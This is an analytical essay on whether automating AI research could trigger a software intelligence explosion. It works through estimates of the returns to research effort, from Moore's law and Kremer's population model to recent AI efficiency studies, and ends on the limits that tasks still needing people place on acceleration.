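The commenter who answered Roth had records of how fast technologies improved, but not of the research behind the improvement. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, put the two together for a range of industries, products and firms. The four economists start from an identity:

growth rate of technology = research productivity × research effort.

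"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures research effort by dividing research spending by the wage of highly skilled workers, which gives the number of researchers the spending could have paid for. Research productivity is the annual percentage improvement per unit of effort.

Computer chips are the simplest case because their growth rate hardly changed. Under Moore's law, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014, while research effort rose 18-fold. By 2014, each unit of effort therefore produced an eighteenth of the percentage improvement it had produced in 1971.

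Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity for crop yields fell by about 5 per cent a year. New drug approvals per unit of effort have fallen to roughly a fifth of their 1970 level. Across the American economy, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s while the growth rate of technology has dropped by nearly half, so research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41.

Other evidence mostly shows the same pattern. Thorstad cites older figures for agriculture in developed countries, where research spending rose by more than 60 per cent between 1971 and 1991 while growth in yields per acre dropped by 15 per cent. The economist Matt Clancy's *Innovation gets (mostly) harder* reviews further studies in which the effort needed for each improvement keeps rising. The blog Nintil mentions a follow-up that applied the same method outside the United States.

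### Two questions about Moore's law

Thorstad asks whether AI research could be an exception to falling research productivity, and uses Moore's law as evidence that it could not. He writes that engineers sustained the law only through "astronomical increases" in labour and capital, which cannot continue. The example is good evidence that returns diminish. If ideas about chips had not become harder to find, 18 times the effort would have made chips improve about 18 times as fast, unless nearly all the extra work was duplicated.

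By the same data, returns to chip research, though diminishing, did not diminish fast enough to stop a simple feedback loop from accelerating. Chip density doubled about 21.5 times in the 43 years from 1971 to 2014, while research effort rose 18-fold, or about 4.2 doublings. Under steady growth, the returns to research effort, r, are the ratio of the two numbers of doublings, or about 5. The simple loop accelerates when r is above 1.

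The difficulty exponent, β, comes out of the same figures. If there is no duplication (λ = 1), β is the yearly fall in research productivity divided by the yearly growth of technology. For chips that is 6.7 per cent divided by 35 per cent, or about 0.2. For the economy it is 5.1 per cent divided by about 1.65 per cent, or 3.1. (These are continuously compounded rates, so 35 per cent a year means a doubling every two years.)

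| | Computer chips, 1971 to 2014 | US economy, since the 1930s |
|---|---|---|
| Research productivity fell by a factor of | 18 | 41 |
| Fall per year | 6.7 per cent | 5.1 per cent |
| Technology improved by a factor of | about 3 million | about 3 |
| Fall in productivity with each doubling of technology | 13 per cent | 88 per cent |
| Difficulty exponent, β | 0.2 | 3.1 |
| Returns to research effort, r | about 5 | about 0.3 |

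Research productivity fell faster per year for chips than for the economy as a whole, which is why chips became the standard example of diminishing returns. Yet chips easily pass the threshold for acceleration, while the economy falls far short of it. The yearly fall is misleading because it depends on how quickly researchers use up ideas as well as how quickly the remaining ideas get harder. Chips went through about 21 doublings in the time the economy took to double once.

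A commentator in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* found it odd that anyone would be surprised by the result. By his count, chips had become about 32 million times as dense since the early 1970s, and the next doubling needed 25 times as many researchers as the first. His figure for effort is higher than the published one, but the ratio hardly changes, because 25 doublings of density for 4.6 doublings of effort also give an r of about 5.

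Whether a closed loop accelerates depends on the absolute gain per unit of effort, measured here in transistors rather than percentages, and that gain rose. A chip in 2014 had about 3 million times as many transistors as one in 1971, so the same percentage improvement added about 3 million times as many. Research effort had grown 18-fold, so each unit of effort added roughly 165,000 times as many transistors as in 1971.

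The estimate of r for chips is also hard to overturn by correcting the data. If research effort had risen a hundredfold, r would still be above 3, and after a thousandfold rise it would be above 2. It would fall to 1 only if effort had grown by a factor of 3 million, as much as density did. The estimate also doesn't depend on how much work researchers duplicated. If λ were 0.6 instead of 1, β would be about 0.12, and their ratio, r, would stay the same.

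### Why chips did not explode

Chips improved at a nearly constant percentage rate for four decades, though an r of 5 might have suggested that they would improve faster and faster. The simple loop assumes that doubling the technology doubles research effort, but a semiconductor company that doubled the density of its chips did not thereby get twice as many engineers. The industry's researchers came from universities, and their number depended on company budgets. Better chips helped somewhat, since they brought in revenue and ran the software that engineers used to design the next generation.

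Research effort rose by about 14 per cent with each doubling of density. When r is 5, that is the increase needed to hold the growth rate constant, and a larger one would have accelerated growth. Had effort doubled each time, these exponents imply that each doubling of density would have taken only 57 per cent as long as the last. If the first had taken two years, infinitely many doublings would have been complete within five years, before the end of 1976. No industry could build factories that fast, so the calculation isn't a realistic forecast. But it does show that returns to research were high enough for growth to accelerate, and that the pace stayed steady because denser chips did too little to increase research effort.

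For the economy as a whole, diminishing returns are an obstacle in addition to the weak link. With β at 3.1, if research effort grew only as fast as technology, each doubling of technology would take more than four times as long as the last. Sceptics who argue that returns are too low for an explosion are therefore better off citing the economy-wide figure than Moore's law.

### When technology multiplied people

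Human history contains a loop in which better technology did lead to more researchers. *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993) models it with two assumptions. The first is that each person has the same chance of inventing something, regardless of population size. An invention takes no more work to make when more people use it, so twice as many people produce twice as many useful ideas, and technology grows at a percentage rate proportional to population. The second assumption, from Thomas Malthus, is that population rises to the maximum that the available technology can support. Together, these assumptions imply that population's growth rate is proportional to population itself, so population grows super-exponentially, with a finite-time singularity.

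The record fits this fairly well until recently. By Kremer's figures, population grew by less than 0.001 per cent a year from 200,000 BC to 10,000 BC, 0.037 per cent from then until AD 1, and 0.073 per cent from AD 1 to 1600. In the 1960s it grew by about 2 per cent a year. The early population estimates are crude, but Kremer points out that random errors in them would tend to hide the pattern. If the estimate for one date is too low, growth from that date looks too fast, so small populations would wrongly appear to grow quickly.

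He also found something close to a natural experiment. Around 10,000 BC, melting ice raised the seas and cut off the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island from the Old World and from one another. If technology depends on the number of potential inventors, the larger regions should have pulled ahead, and by 1500 they had. The Old World was the most advanced, followed by the Americas and then Australia. The Tasmanians lacked boomerangs and spear-throwers and had lost the ability to make bone tools, and the people of Flinders Island had died out. The chance of getting that exact order at random is 1 in 120. But five regions are a small sample, and they differed in other ways, such as the quality of their land.

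Kremer's simplest model assumes that ideas do not get harder to find, but he shows that growth can accelerate without that assumption. He replaces his research equation with Jones's and keeps the Malthusian limit on population. If P is the population and s is the share of farm output that goes to the owners of land, then in the notation used for AI,

growth rate of P is proportional to P^(λ − sβ).

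Growth accelerates whenever the exponent is positive, which requires r to exceed s. Kremer considers one-third a generous estimate of s. With that value, and with λ and β both at 1, the exponent is two-thirds. Researchers then make constant absolute improvements for a given population, so the percentage gain from each person halves every time technology doubles, but population growth still speeds up.

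The threshold is lower than in the simple AI loop because population grew more than proportionally with technology. When s is one-third, a doubling of technology supports eight times as many people at the same standard of living. If the model also includes tools and other capital, which grow along with the population, the relevant share of land falls to about a tenth, and so does the threshold. Even an r of 0.3, the modern figure for the whole American economy, would then have been enough. An estimate of r is therefore of little use without knowing how strongly the technology in question multiplies its researchers.

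### How the population loop broke

The equation from von Foerster's group made world population infinite on Friday 13 November 2026, a date presumably chosen as a joke. Kremer's model contains the same singularity, and he explains why the world was never going to reach it. Population cannot grow at unlimited speed, because people take years to have and raise children. As technology improved faster and faster, population growth eventually failed to keep up, and income per person rose. Rising incomes at first led people to have more surviving children, but beyond a certain income they had fewer, perhaps because their time became more valuable and education mattered more. Population growth therefore slowed just as technology was advancing fastest.

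The break came because societies used more of their new productivity to live better and less of it to have more people, and it would have come even if ideas had not become harder to find. An AI company faces a similar choice when better software frees up computing power, since it can run more AI researchers or serve more customers. But the company can add AI researchers without waiting twenty years for them to grow up, and their number does not depend on how many children families choose to have.

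In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) describe constant exponential growth as a recent anomaly, although economists often treat steady growth of about 2 per cent a year as normal. They see no reason why growth could not accelerate again, as it did at the Industrial Revolution. In their account, capital grows along with output, but labour has not done so since family sizes fell. Machines that could replace workers would restore that link. However, automating research alone might not be enough to accelerate growth if research has limits that extra workers cannot overcome.

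### Rival theories of growth

Bloom and colleagues were also trying to settle a dispute among economists about why growth has not sped up although research effort has risen many times over. In semi-endogenous theory, which began with Jones, the reason is that ideas get harder to find. In the rival second-wave endogenous growth theory, a larger population invents a wider range of products and spreads its researchers among them. Each product then has about as many researchers as before and improves at the same rate, so growth does not speed up even though ideas are no harder to find.

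Research effort on single products such as chips and maize has risen many times over, though it should have stayed roughly constant if researchers were merely spreading out across more products. The economist Philip Trammell argues in *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation* that this does not settle the debate between the schools. Following a 2025 paper by Philippe Aghion and colleagues, he says that individual products may become harder to improve while entrepreneurs keep replacing them with new ones that still have easy improvements left. For example, someone who studied only vacuum tubes would have seen research productivity collapse and missed the transistor that replaced them.

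If the second-wave school is right, the economy-wide r of 0.3 is too pessimistic as a measure of how fast ideas get harder to find, because much of the additional research effort went into product variety. Even so, automation need not cause an even faster explosion. Trammell found that nearly all second-wave models absurdly imply that an economy could produce infinite output in an arbitrarily short time by rapidly cutting its range of products and concentrating its researchers on the remainder. The exception is a 1998 model by Alwyn Young, which avoids this by assuming that extra researchers on the same product soon achieve almost nothing.

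In Jones's equation, Young's assumption moves the problem from β to λ. Perhaps no research team, however large or brilliant, could double the efficiency of an assembly line in five minutes. If improvement has such a maximum rate, full automation would at best produce double-exponential growth, in which robots build more robots and the growth rate of the robot population itself rises exponentially. That rate would rise without limit, but there would be no singularity, and the acceleration might be fairly slow.

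The other response is to accept the implication and suppose that economies have wasted most of their research on slightly different versions of the same things. Automated researchers could then bring extremely fast growth just by coordinating better, without being smarter or more numerous than human researchers were generations ago. Trammell finds this much less plausible, and it is hard to believe that no firm or country would have noticed the waste.

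Trammell's best guess is that the long fall in research productivity is mostly, but not entirely, due to ideas getting harder to find. He also mentions other possible causes, including more red tape and a tendency for people in larger economies to put more effort into capturing existing wealth. To the extent that these are responsible, β is lower than the economy-wide figure of 3.1 suggests, though red tape might slow AI researchers too.

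### Limits of the estimates

Both values of r depend on what counts as research effort. Kremer also combined the long-run record with modern growth rates to estimate λ at 1.2 and β at 0.6, which makes r equal to 2. This is about six times the figure for the American economy, although both describe general technological progress. Much of the difference arises because Kremer counted the whole population as the input. He took population to be growing by 1 per cent a year in the leading economies, and technology by 2 per cent. Research spending has grown several times faster than population because societies have devoted a rising share of their people and money to research. Research effort is a better measure than population for AI because it is closer to what AI would multiply.

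Bloom and colleagues measure research effort by spending, which covers laboratories, instruments and test equipment as well as salaries. Their "effective researchers" therefore combine labour and equipment. An r of 5 for chips means that doubling both would sustain about five doublings of density. AI that doubled only the labour might achieve much less, particularly in an industry whose experiments need very expensive machines.

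Estimates of r also depend on how output is measured. The economy-wide estimate uses the amount that a given quantity of labour and capital can produce, while the estimate for chips uses the number of transistors, and a chip with twice as many transistors is rarely twice as useful. If usefulness rose only with the square root of density, r measured in usefulness would be about 2.6. Some of the gap between chips and the economy may therefore come from the choice of units, and estimates of r for AI software have the same problem.

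Finally, all these estimates come from periods when research effort grew slowly. Chip companies increased their research effort by about 7 per cent a year, which gave them time to train new engineers and find them separate problems to work on. At that pace, growth records can be used to estimate the ratio of λ to β but provide very little information about λ itself, which determines what happens when effort jumps. A laboratory whose AI workforce grew a hundredfold in a year would be far outside the range of the data.

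## Measuring the returns to AI software research

Researchers estimate the returns to AI software research in much the same way as for computer chips. Over a period of steady growth,

r = λ/β = growth rate of software efficiency / growth rate of research effort.

In October 2026, Karthik Tadepalli of the research organisation GovAI applied the formula to recent figures in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. Software efficiency grows at a continuously compounded rate of 0.92 a year, which means that it doubles every 9.0 months. Staff numbers at the leading AI companies grow at 0.86 a year and double every 9.7 months. Therefore

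r = 0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07.

If AI did all the research on a fixed stock of computers, progress would speed up, but only just. The 95 per cent interval for r, the measure of returns to software research, runs from 0.45 to 2.52, and r is above 1, the threshold for acceleration, in 56 per cent of the simulations. In Tadepalli's model, this speed-up is one of two conditions for a software intelligence explosion, and the other is that AI takes over research tasks fast enough.

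### The choice of efficiency measure

The 0.92 figure is an average of four estimates that measure different things. The table uses each efficiency estimate separately and keeps the growth of research effort at 0.86.

| What became more efficient | Period | Growth rate per year | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running a model that reaches a fixed test score | 2024 to 2025 | 1.17 | 1.36 |
| Training a language model to a fixed standard | 2012 to 2023 | 0.99 | 1.15 |
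| Training an image classifier to a fixed standard | 2012 to 2022 | 0.92 | 1.07 |
| Training a language model, counting only gains that do not depend on scale | 2012 to 2023 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

The choice of measure alone moves the estimate of r across the threshold. Tadepalli gives the top row half the weight and each other row a sixth. If the bottom row had half the weight instead, the average would be 0.56 and r would be 0.65.

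The cost of running models deserves the most weight in principle, because it determines how many AI researchers a fixed stock of computers can support. The estimate comes from *The Price of Progress* (2025), which tracks how quickly the price of a given level of performance falls. It uses only models whose weights anyone can download, since competition keeps their sellers' profit margins low. After removing the fall in hardware prices, it finds a saving of about threefold a year. For one test of graduate-level science questions the figure is 3.22-fold, whose natural logarithm is the 1.17 in the table. But the data cover less than two years, and the 90 per cent interval runs from 1.54-fold to 6.75-fold. That uncertainty alone would allow any r from 0.50 to 2.22.

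The estimate for training language models draws on a longer record. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) fits a statistical model to the results of 230 systems, 103 of them transformers, the type of neural network behind today's chatbots. The computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Using the same growth rate of 0.86 for research effort, that interval gives an r between 0.68 and 2.15.

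### Gains that depend on scale

The bottom row of the table is so much lower because of experiments that Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) reported in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They investigated which discoveries had produced the 22,000-fold improvement in training efficiency that earlier work had estimated for 2012 to 2023. They changed one ingredient of a small transformer at a time and measured how much more computation it then needed to reach the same performance. Most of the improvements reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of two. Together with the switch from the LSTM, the older network design that transformers replaced, they reduced it by a factor of 7.9, less than the 21.7 predicted by multiplying the separate reductions.

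Gundlach and colleagues then trained both designs at a range of sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with scale. It needed 7.9 times less computation than the LSTM to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times less to reach a better one. By extrapolation, the advantage was about 77-fold at the computing budgets of 2017. At 2023 budgets they could account for a total gain of 3,360-fold. The switch to transformers contributed 352-fold, and a better balance between model size and training data contributed 3.7-fold. That leaves a factor of only about 2.6 in eleven years, or 9 per cent a year, for everything that works equally well at any scale. (Tadepalli cites a larger total gain, 6,930-fold, but the remainder is the same.)

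Suppose a transformer needs a tenth as much computation as an LSTM in a small training run, and a hundredth as much in a run a thousand times larger. A company that discovers nothing new but makes its training runs a thousand times larger will seem ten times more efficient compared with an LSTM, but no more efficient compared with an early transformer. The computation used to train notable models has grown about fourfold a year, so much of the apparent progress in software may have come from greater computing power. In a software intelligence explosion, the stock of computers is fixed and these gains would stop, so an r that includes them is too high.

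An r of 0.10 is too low, however, because it leaves out the invention of the transformer, which brought a large gain even at the computing budgets of its time. If the 77-fold advantage at 2017 budgets counts as eleven years of progress, efficiency grew at 0.39 a year and r is about 0.46. This figure is rough and, like the lower one, leaves out better training data and everything developers do to improve a model after its main training.

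The largest model in the experiments had only 29 million parameters, so the results for 2023 are a very long extrapolation. They also disagree with the statistical evidence. *Algorithmic progress in language models* credits the transformer with only about a fifth of all algorithmic gains, while in the reconstruction by Gundlach and colleagues its share is about 70 per cent (counting in doublings). Controlled experiments separate causes better than comparisons of models that different people built for different purposes. The statistical paper also acknowledges that its figure may be too low if the transformer's main benefit was to make growing computing power useful.

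A smaller correction can also bring r below 1. Gundlach and colleagues cite an argument by the economist Parker Whitfill that the historical method may overstate total progress about tenfold, because the more efficient models also tended to use more computation. Reducing the estimate of total progress from 22,000-fold to 2,200-fold lowers the growth rate to 0.70 a year and r to 0.81.

### Evidence from chess and other software

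The best records of both progress and effort come from computer chess. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) studied Stockfish, an open-source chess program, from 2013 to 2024. Stockfish's developers estimate how many Elo points each improvement adds. The paper converted these points into the extra computing time that would have strengthened the program equally, and measured research effort by the number of tests of proposed changes.

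The conversion is necessary because Jones's equation does not suit every measure. Erdil and colleagues suggest using it only for a measure that eventually grows exponentially when effort does. Computing time meets this condition better than Elo points, which rise roughly linearly as efficiency grows exponentially.

Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* estimates r for chess research at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15 and a 95 per cent interval of roughly 0.53 to 1.12. Chess research therefore probably falls just short of the threshold, though the data do not rule out a value slightly above it.

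The records for other software are much poorer. Erdil and colleagues looked at image recognition, reinforcement learning (in which a program learns by trial and error), and programs that solve logical and optimisation problems. In each field they had only one average growth rate for efficiency, and they measured research effort by the number of different authors publishing on the subject. They started with a wide range of plausible values for r and used the single data point to narrow it.

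Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, lists central estimates of 1.4 for image recognition, 1.6 for reinforcement learning, 3.5 for logic solvers and 1.1 for linear programming, a standard type of optimisation. All four are above 1, but none by a statistically significant margin. Epoch AI gives more weight to the chess result because the chess data are better, although chess is less like the development of language models than image recognition is.

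Erdil and colleagues also found that often no available measure of effort explained a technology's progress significantly better than assuming that effort had no effect at all (λ = 0). This does not show that research is useless, because when effort and efficiency both rise smoothly for years, many explanations fit the data equally well.

### Estimates that rely on judgement

Eth and Davidson combined these results into a best guess of 1 to 4 for r. They also considered algorithms in general, whose efficiency on large problems improved by a median of 28 per cent a year, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7 per cent. This gives an r of 4, which they advise readers to take with "an especially large grain of salt". Their guess also allows for two kinds of progress that the data don't cover, each of which might double r: techniques applied after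 a model's main training, and abilities that earlier systems lacked. They then lowered the range to about 0.5 to 2, because a fixed stock of computers would limit experiments and leave no new scales of hardware to explore.

Davidson and Thomas Houlden later set out a more detailed series of adjustments in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), starting from the image recognition estimate.

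| Adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting estimate for image recognition | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also makes models more capable | 2.8 |
| Improvements after the main training | 4 |
| No growth in computing power for experiments | 3 |
| No new scales of hardware to explore | 1.7 |
| Easy software gains used up by 2030 | 1.2 |

The adjustment from 3 to 1.7 has a fairly direct basis in data. Image classifiers doubled in efficiency every 9 months by one method, but every 16 months by a method that holds performance fixed, so Davidson and Houlden multiply r by 9/16. The doubling from 1.4 to 2.8 is more speculative, a compromise between small machine learning experiments, which suggest a factor of about 1.7, and studies of human productivity, which suggest about 2.5. The final estimate of r would be about 1.0 with a factor of 1.7 and 1.5 with a factor of 2.5.

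They got their final range of 0.4 to 3.6 by dividing and multiplying the central estimate by three. The range expresses the authors' uncertainty and is not a statistical interval, although it looks like one beside the chess result. The probabilities they assign within it imply about a 60 per cent chance that r is above 1.

Davidson and Houlden also made an estimate that ignores new abilities and counts only reductions in the cost of running a model. This lowers the starting estimate from 1.4 to about 1, because a fourfold gain in training efficiency makes models only two to four times cheaper to run. Including other savings, such as those from training a small model to imitate a large one, raises the estimate to between 1 and 2.

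### Counting papers in three fields

Anson Ho of Epoch AI and Parker Whitfill produced new estimates in 2025 for image recognition, reinforcement learning and language models. They measured research effort by published papers and used the same statistical approach as the earlier work with single data points. Their central estimates of r lie between about 1.2 and 1.9. The highest is 1.89 for language models, with a 90 per cent interval of 1.07 to 3.21. The estimate for image recognition is 1.26 (0.73 to 2.09). Reinforcement learning has the widest interval, from 0.38 to 2.71.

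The interval for language models, the most relevant of the three fields, is the only one entirely above 1. But the interval describes how well the numbers fit the model, and doesn't allow for the possibility that papers are the wrong measure of effort or that growing computing power produced some of the gains. When Ho and Whitfill instead measured effort at OpenAI by a combination of staff and computing power, effort grew at about 1.15 a year and training efficiency at about 1.1, which puts r at 0.96.

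### From returns to dates

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses the three estimates based on papers to calculate how quickly progress could accelerate after full automation. Averaged over the three fields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01. Each doubling of software quality then multiplies the rate of progress by 2^0.39, or 1.31, so each doubling takes 76 per cent as long as the last. The rate rises tenfold after about 8.5 doublings.

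For the first doubling they use 4.5 months, a recent estimate for the efficiency of training. Nine doublings then take

4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months.

By then, a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. The same equation reaches infinity less than two months later. The calculation starts from today's pace, so it leaves out any jump in speed when AI takes over the research. Such a jump would bring all these dates forward.

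The weak point is the value of λ. At 1.40, doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, so there are increasing returns to adding researchers. The usual assumption is that λ is below 1 because some researchers duplicate each other's work. In some fields a larger community might help each member work faster, but Ho and Whitfill themselves regard exponents this high as unrealistic. They hope that the ratio of λ to β is more reliable than either number alone, which is reasonable because the ratio can be inferred from steady growth, but little else can. However, the timing also depends on the difference between the exponents.

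The table repeats the calculation with other values of λ. The top three rows keep r at 1.39, the value that Chan and colleagues' exponents imply, and the bottom row uses Tadepalli's 1.07. The first doubling takes 4.5 months in every row.

| r | λ | Each doubling, compared with the last | Doublings until progress is ten times as fast | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.39 | 1.40 | 0.76 times as long | 9 | 17 months |
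| 1.39 | 1.00 | 0.82 times as long | 12 | 23 months |
| 1.39 | 0.60 | 0.89 times as long | 20 | 37 months |
| 1.07 | 0.60 | 0.97 times as long | 85 | 12.6 years |

Davidson and Houlden assume a λ of 0.6 to account for duplication among researchers. With that value, the same r gives a tenfold acceleration in about three years instead of a year and a half. Software must also improve about a millionfold by then, instead of about 500-fold, and r has to stay at 1.39 throughout. A fixed stock of computers could not plausibly deliver anything close to the 85 doublings in the bottom row. An r of 1.07 is above the threshold, but the resulting growth would be hard to distinguish from steady exponential growth.

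### Which way the errors run

Estimates that attribute all past progress to research effort are probably too high in one respect, because computing power grew at the same time. Chan and colleagues point out that historical data cannot distinguish gains that researchers produced from those that more computing power produced or made possible. The experiments on transformers and LSTMs suggest that this error could be large. A related source of error is that most studies measure training efficiency, which may improve faster than the efficiency of running a model.

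Leaving out improvements made after the main training has the opposite effect. According to Eth and Davidson, individual improvements of this kind, such as better prompts or software that lets a model use tools, often raise performance in a particular area as much as five times the training computation would. But the effect on r depends on how quickly new techniques arrive, not on how valuable each one is. A single fivefold gain that nobody can repeat would make AI more capable without making continued growth any easier.

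Errors in counting research effort can bias estimates of r in either direction. Language models use many ideas from neighbouring fields. The transformer, for example, relies on "residual connections", which owe much to work on image recognition. A count of papers about language leaves that work out. If the neighbouring fields were growing more slowly than language research, total effort grew more slowly than the count suggests, and the true r is higher than the estimate. If they were growing faster, the true r is lower.

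The number of authors is also a poor measure of how much work each of them did, or how good it was. If a fashionable field attracts many people who contribute little, the count grows faster than useful effort and the estimate of r comes out too low. Counting researchers also leaves out the computing power they use for experiments, which Erdil and colleagues mention as an input that a study of software could easily miss.

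The definition of the field can affect r as much as the choice of efficiency measure. Tadepalli uses staff growth at leading companies, but research and engineering staff across the AI sector grow by only about 23 per cent a year. Dividing 0.92 by that slower rate gives an r of about 4.4. If effort includes experimental computing power as well as staff, it grows faster, at 1.15 a year, and r is 0.80. The sector-wide count probably includes many people who do nothing to advance the best models, while the count at leading companies omits outsiders whose ideas those companies use.

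The staff and efficiency figures also cover different periods. The staff figures begin in late 2022, when the release of ChatGPT set off a rush of hiring, while some of the efficiency figures go back to 2012. If research effort grew more slowly in the earlier years, dividing old progress by new hiring makes the estimate of r too low. The hiring may also not have had its full effect yet. In Jones's equation, a sudden increase in the growth of effort speeds up progress only gradually, so the ratio understates r until growth is steady again.

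Researchers cannot yet calculate the combined effect of these errors. Most central estimates lie between 0.8 and 2, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because several estimates start from the same image recognition data or use the same method of counting authors. The estimates do not support a confident prediction that progress will either accelerate or slow down.

### Experiments that could narrow the range

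Ho and Whitfill think that researchers have learned most of what they can from the historical data, and propose controlled experiments instead. One would measure how much software progress comes from better training data, for instance by training an old algorithm on new data and a new algorithm on old data, then comparing the results. Ho and Whitfill would consider an explosion less likely if most progress came from data, though they note that AI systems could also help produce and filter data.

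Another proposal is to give researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and see how many useful improvements they find. Historically, the companies with the most computing power have also tended to have more researchers, so nobody can tell which of the two produced the improvements. Random budgets would remove that correlation. A similar trial could estimate λ directly by varying the number of AI agents working on a problem while holding their total computing power for experiments fixed.

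Ho and Whitfill also want to test whether algorithms that work well in small training runs keep their advantage in large ones. If they usually do, researchers can make discoveries with little computing power, and a fixed stock of computers limits them less. Gundlach and colleagues have run a small version of this test. Extending it to the largest models would require as much computing power as the leading companies use to train them, so very few organisations could do it.

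Some of the missing evidence already exists inside those companies. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring the companies to report how fast their algorithms improve and how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI researchers. The rate of algorithmic improvement would be the most valuable of these figures. In Tadepalli's simulations, knowing it exactly would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether a software intelligence explosion occurs, compared with 24 per cent for all the other inputs together.

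## Research tasks that still need people

The estimates of r, the returns to research effort, show whether progress would accelerate if AI did all the research. People still do much of it, and self-improvement that depends partly on their work can slow down even when r is well above 1.

Suppose a researcher spends half her time writing code and the other half choosing experiments and interpreting the results. If AI makes the coding ten times faster, a project that used to take 100 hours takes 55, and she completes 1.8 times as many projects. If AI makes the coding a thousand times faster, the project takes just over 50 hours and she completes almost twice as many. Further improvements in coding hardly help her, because every project still needs 50 hours of her own thought.

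Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how easily one task can replace another. When σ is 0, research needs its tasks in fixed proportions, as a walker needs left and right shoes, and the scarcest task limits output. When σ is higher, more of one task can partly make up for less of another. A team that can run many more experiments, for instance, can choose them less carefully. But as long as σ is below 1, a shortage of one kind of work limits total output, however abundant the others become.

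### The ceiling on unlimited AI labour

Let α be the share of research tasks that AI can do, and L the number of human staff. Even if AI labour were unlimited, total research effort could not exceed

L · (1−α)^(−1/(1−σ)).

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* derives this bound by combining two effects. First, people can move from the automated tasks to the remaining ones. If AI does 90 per cent of the tasks, the same staff can do ten times as much of the remaining tenth. When σ is 0, this is the only effect, so research effort rises at most 10-fold. Second, when σ is above 0, the abundant automated work partly substitutes for the scarce human work. At a σ of 0.61, this multiplies the limit by another 37, so research effort can rise about 370-fold.

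| Share of tasks AI can do | Largest increase if σ is 0 | If σ is 0.5 | If σ is 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 2-fold | 4-fold | 5.9-fold |
| 90 per cent | 10-fold | 100-fold | about 370-fold |
| 99 per cent | 100-fold | 10,000-fold | about 134,000-fold |

The value of σ therefore matters a great deal, but it is poorly known. Tadepalli took 0.61 from an Epoch AI model of economy-wide automation. His range runs from 0 to 0.83, and at 0.83, automating half the tasks would allow a 59-fold increase.

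Companies would fall short of the 370-fold ceiling because their computers can supply only a limited amount of AI labour. With 90 per cent of tasks automated and σ at 0.61, AI labour equal to 100 times the human staff would raise research effort 68-fold, and 1,000 times would raise it about 207-fold. Progress would speed up less than effort because AI researchers duplicate some of each other's work. If the duplication exponent λ is 0.6, even a 370-fold increase in effort makes progress only about 35 times as fast.

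The bound also exposes a gap in Favaro and Clark's essay for Anthropic. They suppose that Claude never learns to choose research directions well and that people spend most of their time on this small remaining part of the work, and they conclude that the evidence still implies "compounding acceleration". If the remaining part stays at 5 per cent, research effort can rise at most 20-fold when σ is 0, or about 2,200-fold when it is 0.61. Either increase would transform the industry, but only once. After that, a fixed staff doing a fixed share of the tasks would hold research effort near the ceiling while ideas kept getting harder to find. Progress could keep accelerating only if the share of work that needs people kept shrinking.

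### Two conditions for an explosion

Tadepalli's model works out how fast it has to shrink. The model has a fixed human staff and a fixed stock of computers, and AI can improve in two ways. Greater efficiency means that the same computers supply more research labour on the tasks AI can already do. Greater capability means that AI can do a larger share of the tasks. When the technology level rises by 1 per cent, efficiency rises by η per cent and the human-only share of tasks shrinks by μ per cent. In the long run, progress accelerates only if both

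λη > β and λμ > (1−σ)β,

where β is the difficulty exponent.

The first condition is the familiar r > 1. In the simple loop, η was 1 because research labour grew at the same rate as the technology. The second condition is that the ceiling set by human work rises fast enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. This is harder to meet when σ is low, because AI labour then does less to relieve a shortage of human work.

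Fast progress in either efficiency or capability cannot make up for slow progress in the other. If only efficiency improves fast enough, the company has more and more AI researchers waiting for the same few people. Economists call this the Baumol effect, in which the activities that improve slowly take up a growing share of the total cost until they determine the overall pace. If only capability improves fast enough, AI can eventually do almost everything, but there isn't enough of it. A company that can run 1,000 AI workers still has 1,000 when they learn new skills, and it must spread them over more tasks.

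In the model, growth can accelerate towards a finite-time singularity even if some tasks always need people, as long as the share of those tasks shrinks quickly enough. An outside observer can therefore look for the conditions of an explosion before AI has taken over all the research.

The two conditions concern only the long run, so they also allow a large temporary acceleration. At a σ of 0.61, increasing automation from 50 to 90 per cent raises the ceiling on research effort more than sixtyfold, even if automation then stops.

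### Task length as a stand-in for automation

Nobody has published a complete list of AI research tasks with a record of which ones AI can do. Tadepalli instead uses METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks and finds the task length at which an AI system succeeds half the time, which it calls the system's time horizon. Since 2023, the time horizon of the best systems has doubled about every 131 days, a continuously compounded growth rate of 1.93 a year.

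To work out how much more research a longer horizon would automate, we need to know how much of the work consists of long tasks. Tadepalli estimates this from 96 of METR's tasks and finds that, above a certain length, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 per cent of the work that still needs people. If half the work needs people today, one doubling would leave 20 per cent and the next 8 per cent.

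Some of the longer horizons came from larger training runs, which would not continue on a fixed stock of computers. Tadepalli attributes 46 per cent of the growth to software. The capability returns, which correspond to r for the second condition, are then

(1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93) / ((1 − 0.61) × 0.86) ≈ 3.5,

or 3.45 before rounding. The 1.31 describes how quickly long tasks become rare, and 0.86 is the annual growth rate of research staff. Each doubling of cumulative research effort thus shrinks the human-only share by a factor of about 2.5 and raises the ceiling on research about 11-fold. A twofold rise would be enough to sustain the next doubling of effort.

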